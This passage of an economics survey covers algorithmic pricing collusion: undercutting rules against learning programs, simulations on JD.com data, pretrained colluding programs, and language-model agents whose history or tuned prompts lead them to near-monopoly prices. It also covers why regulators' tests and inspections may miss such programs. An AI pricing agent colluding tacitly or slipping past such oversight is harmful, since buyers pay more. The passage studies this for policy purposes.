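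The demand formula gives the profits that complete the table. A learner facing the rule earns about 0.31. Two rule-followers would undercut each other down to the Nash price and earn 0.223 each:

| Owner's program | Rival learns | Rival undercuts by rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learns | 0.320 | 0.31 |
| Undercuts by rule | 0.361 | 0.223 |

An owner does best by using the rule against a learner and a learner against the rule. Two selfish owners would therefore end up with one of each, and buyers would pay more than if both sellers learned. Wang and colleagues also derive conditions under which this combination is the equilibrium. When the products are very similar, prices cycle instead.

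The undercutting rule counts as built-in knowledge because a designer supplies it and the program's rewards never change it. It specifies how to respond to a competitor but contains nothing about demand. In this case, the owner wants the built-in rule, and the rule harms buyers.

This result also depends on the learner's patience. Wang and colleagues prove the result for a simplified market with two prices and a rule that matches the learner's last price. A learner that switches permanently to the low price gains in the first round and loses the same amount in every later round, so keeping the high price is at least as good when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. If a firm sets a new price every four hours, a factor of 0.5 per round means valuing tomorrow's profit at less than 2 percent of today's, so almost any real firm is patient enough.

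### A test with estimated demand

Wang and colleagues used March 2018 records from the Chinese retailer JD.com to test whether the rule would also be profitable under more realistic demand. They picked five products that shoppers often clicked on together, which suggests they are close substitutes. About 25,000 consumers had clicked on at least one of them. In the estimated model, shoppers first decide which products are worth inspecting, given the prices and the effort involved, and then buy one or none.

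Two simulations compared the second-largest seller's earnings under Q-learning and under the undercutting rule. In the first, the largest seller used Q-learning and the three smallest followed the rule. The second-largest seller earned 4.9 percent more with the rule than with Q-learning, and 9.02 percent more with the most profitable size of undercut. In the second simulation, one of the three smallest sellers also used Q-learning, and the gains were 3.9 and 6.8 percent.

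These gains are smaller than the 13 percent in the simple market but large enough to matter to a shop. They depend on some strong assumptions. Wang and colleagues inferred the sellers' costs by assuming that the observed prices were a Nash equilibrium, and no simulated seller could charge less than its Nash price. The best undercut also came from comparing finished simulations, which a real seller could not do in advance.

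### Programs that arrive already trained

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) let owners choose among trained programs. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the market of Calvano and colleagues and sorted the programs into three groups. One group had colluded little with their training partners. Another had colluded but did badly against a rival that exploited them, and the third had colluded and also held up against such a rival.

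Each owner picks either a group and a learning rate or a program with random starting estimates. The program then competes for 10,000 rounds against one it did not train with, which takes about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. All profits from those rounds count, and training costs nothing.

When both firms had costs of 1, collusion survived even though each owner chose its program selfishly. In one equilibrium, both owners choose a program that colludes but can be exploited, and let it learn fast. The profit index is then about 0.7. In another, owners mix this choice with slower-learning programs that resist exploitation, and the index is about 0.5. Carissimo and colleagues' near-competitive result therefore doesn't extend to programs that are already trained when they enter the market. Steady high prices also don't prove that the programs' designers coordinated.

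The collusion depended on the number of rounds and the sellers' costs. With only 3,000 rounds, owners moved towards programs that resist exploitation, and collusion decreased. It also decreased when both sellers' costs fell to 0.8, because undercutting became more tempting. When only one seller's cost fell to 0.8, that seller's owner chose programs that had colluded little, and collusion did not last. Calvano and colleagues had found high profits with even more unequal costs, but they gave both sellers the same settings.

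Luo and colleagues lowered the programs' starting estimates, which amounts to building in a belief that the rival is less likely to cooperate. When owners could choose between hopeful and pessimistic programs, the equilibria contained only pessimistic ones that resisted exploitation, and there was less collusion. In this case, the owners' self-interest favours a built-in belief that also helps buyers.

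The result for language-model agents was less reassuring. Owners chose which past games their agent would read about and what strategic advice it would get. In a small test with GPT-5-mini, four possible prices and 50 rounds, giving the agent a history of play against tit-for-tat formed an equilibrium, and so did giving it a history against a Q-learning program that colluded but resisted exploitation. Agents with these histories earned close to the monopoly profit when they played each other, whereas agents with no history mostly charged the competitive price. So an owner can build in an expectation of cooperation without instructing the agent to collude.

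### When an owner prefers a slow learner

A program that is certain to reach the competitive price can still benefit its owner by getting there slowly. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies two firms that each charge a high or a low price. Each earns 8 if both charge the high price and −1 if both charge the low price. If their prices differ, the lower-priced firm earns 9 and the other earns −3.

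The low price always earns more, by 1 against a high-priced rival and by 2 against a low-priced one. If the rival charges the high price with probability $y$, the average gain is $2-y$. A firm's program lowers its own probability $x$ of charging the high price in proportion to that gain:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\gamma}{2}\,(2-y)$$

The owner chooses only the learning rate $\gamma$. A faster program undercuts sooner, which is profitable, but it also makes the low price more attractive to the rival. The rival's program then speeds up, and the profitable period ends earlier.

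In the worked example, both firms start with a 90 percent chance of charging the high price. If the rival's learning rate is 1, the owner does best with a rate of about 0.908. The rival's owner then wants a slower rate too, and in equilibrium both choose about 0.479. By the formula, prices take about 2.5 units of time to become fully competitive at that rate, compared with 1.2 if both rates were 1. The equilibrium rate is proportional to how heavily owners discount the future, so owners who discount half as much choose programs that take twice as long to reach competitive prices.

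In other markets, an owner always profits from faster learning, because undercutting a high-priced rival gains at least as much as matching a low-priced one. Owners then keep speeding up their learning until they reach a technical limit. The market of Calvano and colleagues does not meet this condition if sellers can charge only the Nash price or the monopoly price. Cutting the price there gains about 0.03 against a high-priced rival and 0.10 against a low-priced one. Slow learning could therefore be profitable, although the proof of an equilibrium also requires the loss from a rival's switch to low prices to be large enough.

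Speed has a different effect when it means how often a firm can change its price. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, find that each firm wants a different speed from its rival's, so their speeds differ in equilibrium. The faster firm charges less and earns more than the slower one. Owners acting separately choose different technologies here, as they do with Wang and colleagues' rule and learner.

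### Tuning for profit after installation

An owner that installs protective knowledge may later change it. Firms revise their software, and with language-model agents they can have another model rewrite the instructions. Tian (2026) tested this in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, using two sellers that shared one set of instructions. After each batch of simulated markets, a model revised the instructions to raise profits.

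The sellers charged high prices even before the tuning. Nobody had told the revising model to make them collude, but after three rounds of tuning their prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to the monopoly level, though total profit hardly changed. The pattern also held in markets with different demand that were not used in the tuning.

The experiment didn't start with instructions that protected buyers, so it doesn't show that tuning removes such instructions. But a process that keeps whatever raises profit wouldn't favor keeping a sentence that lowers it. Because the competing agents shared instructions, the experiment was also closer to one supplier tuning software for both competitors than to two owners working separately. Separate owners might tune their agents to undercut each other.

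### What owners want and what others must require

Owners have their own reasons to install some kinds of knowledge. A program that can work out what its untried prices would earn needs fewer costly experiments, and a robot's owner pays for at least some of the damage in a crash. Regulators therefore rarely have to require such knowledge, although an owner that profits when prices fall slowly may not want its program to make full use of it.

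Restraint is different because it benefits buyers at the owner's expense. An owner gives up profit if its program gives weight to buyers' losses, for example, or keeps experimenting after it has found a profitable price. An owner may even leave an honest mistake uncorrected, since demand models that ignore rivals can raise both sellers' profits. Restraint is unlikely to last unless someone outside the firm requires it, or legal damages or new competitors change what is profitable.

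Carissimo and colleagues propose requiring owners to show that they set their programs to maximise their own profit, without coordinating with a rival. They also suggest a price test, which treats noisy, similar and low prices as consistent with independent design and other patterns as suspect. But an owner acting alone can do best by choosing Wang's rule-follower or Luo's trained colluders. These programs would meet the first requirement despite harming buyers, and the price test would wrongly suggest that their owners had coordinated.

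Authorities could also inspect the program. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* argues that economic structure written into a program is easier to police than learned behaviour, because authorities could label the program collusive and ban it. That works if the harmful part looks harmful. A rule to undercut the lowest price looks like competition, and its harmful effect appears only when the rival is a learner. An inspector would have to run the program against several kinds of rivals, check the prices buyers end up paying, and repeat the test whenever the owner retunes the program.
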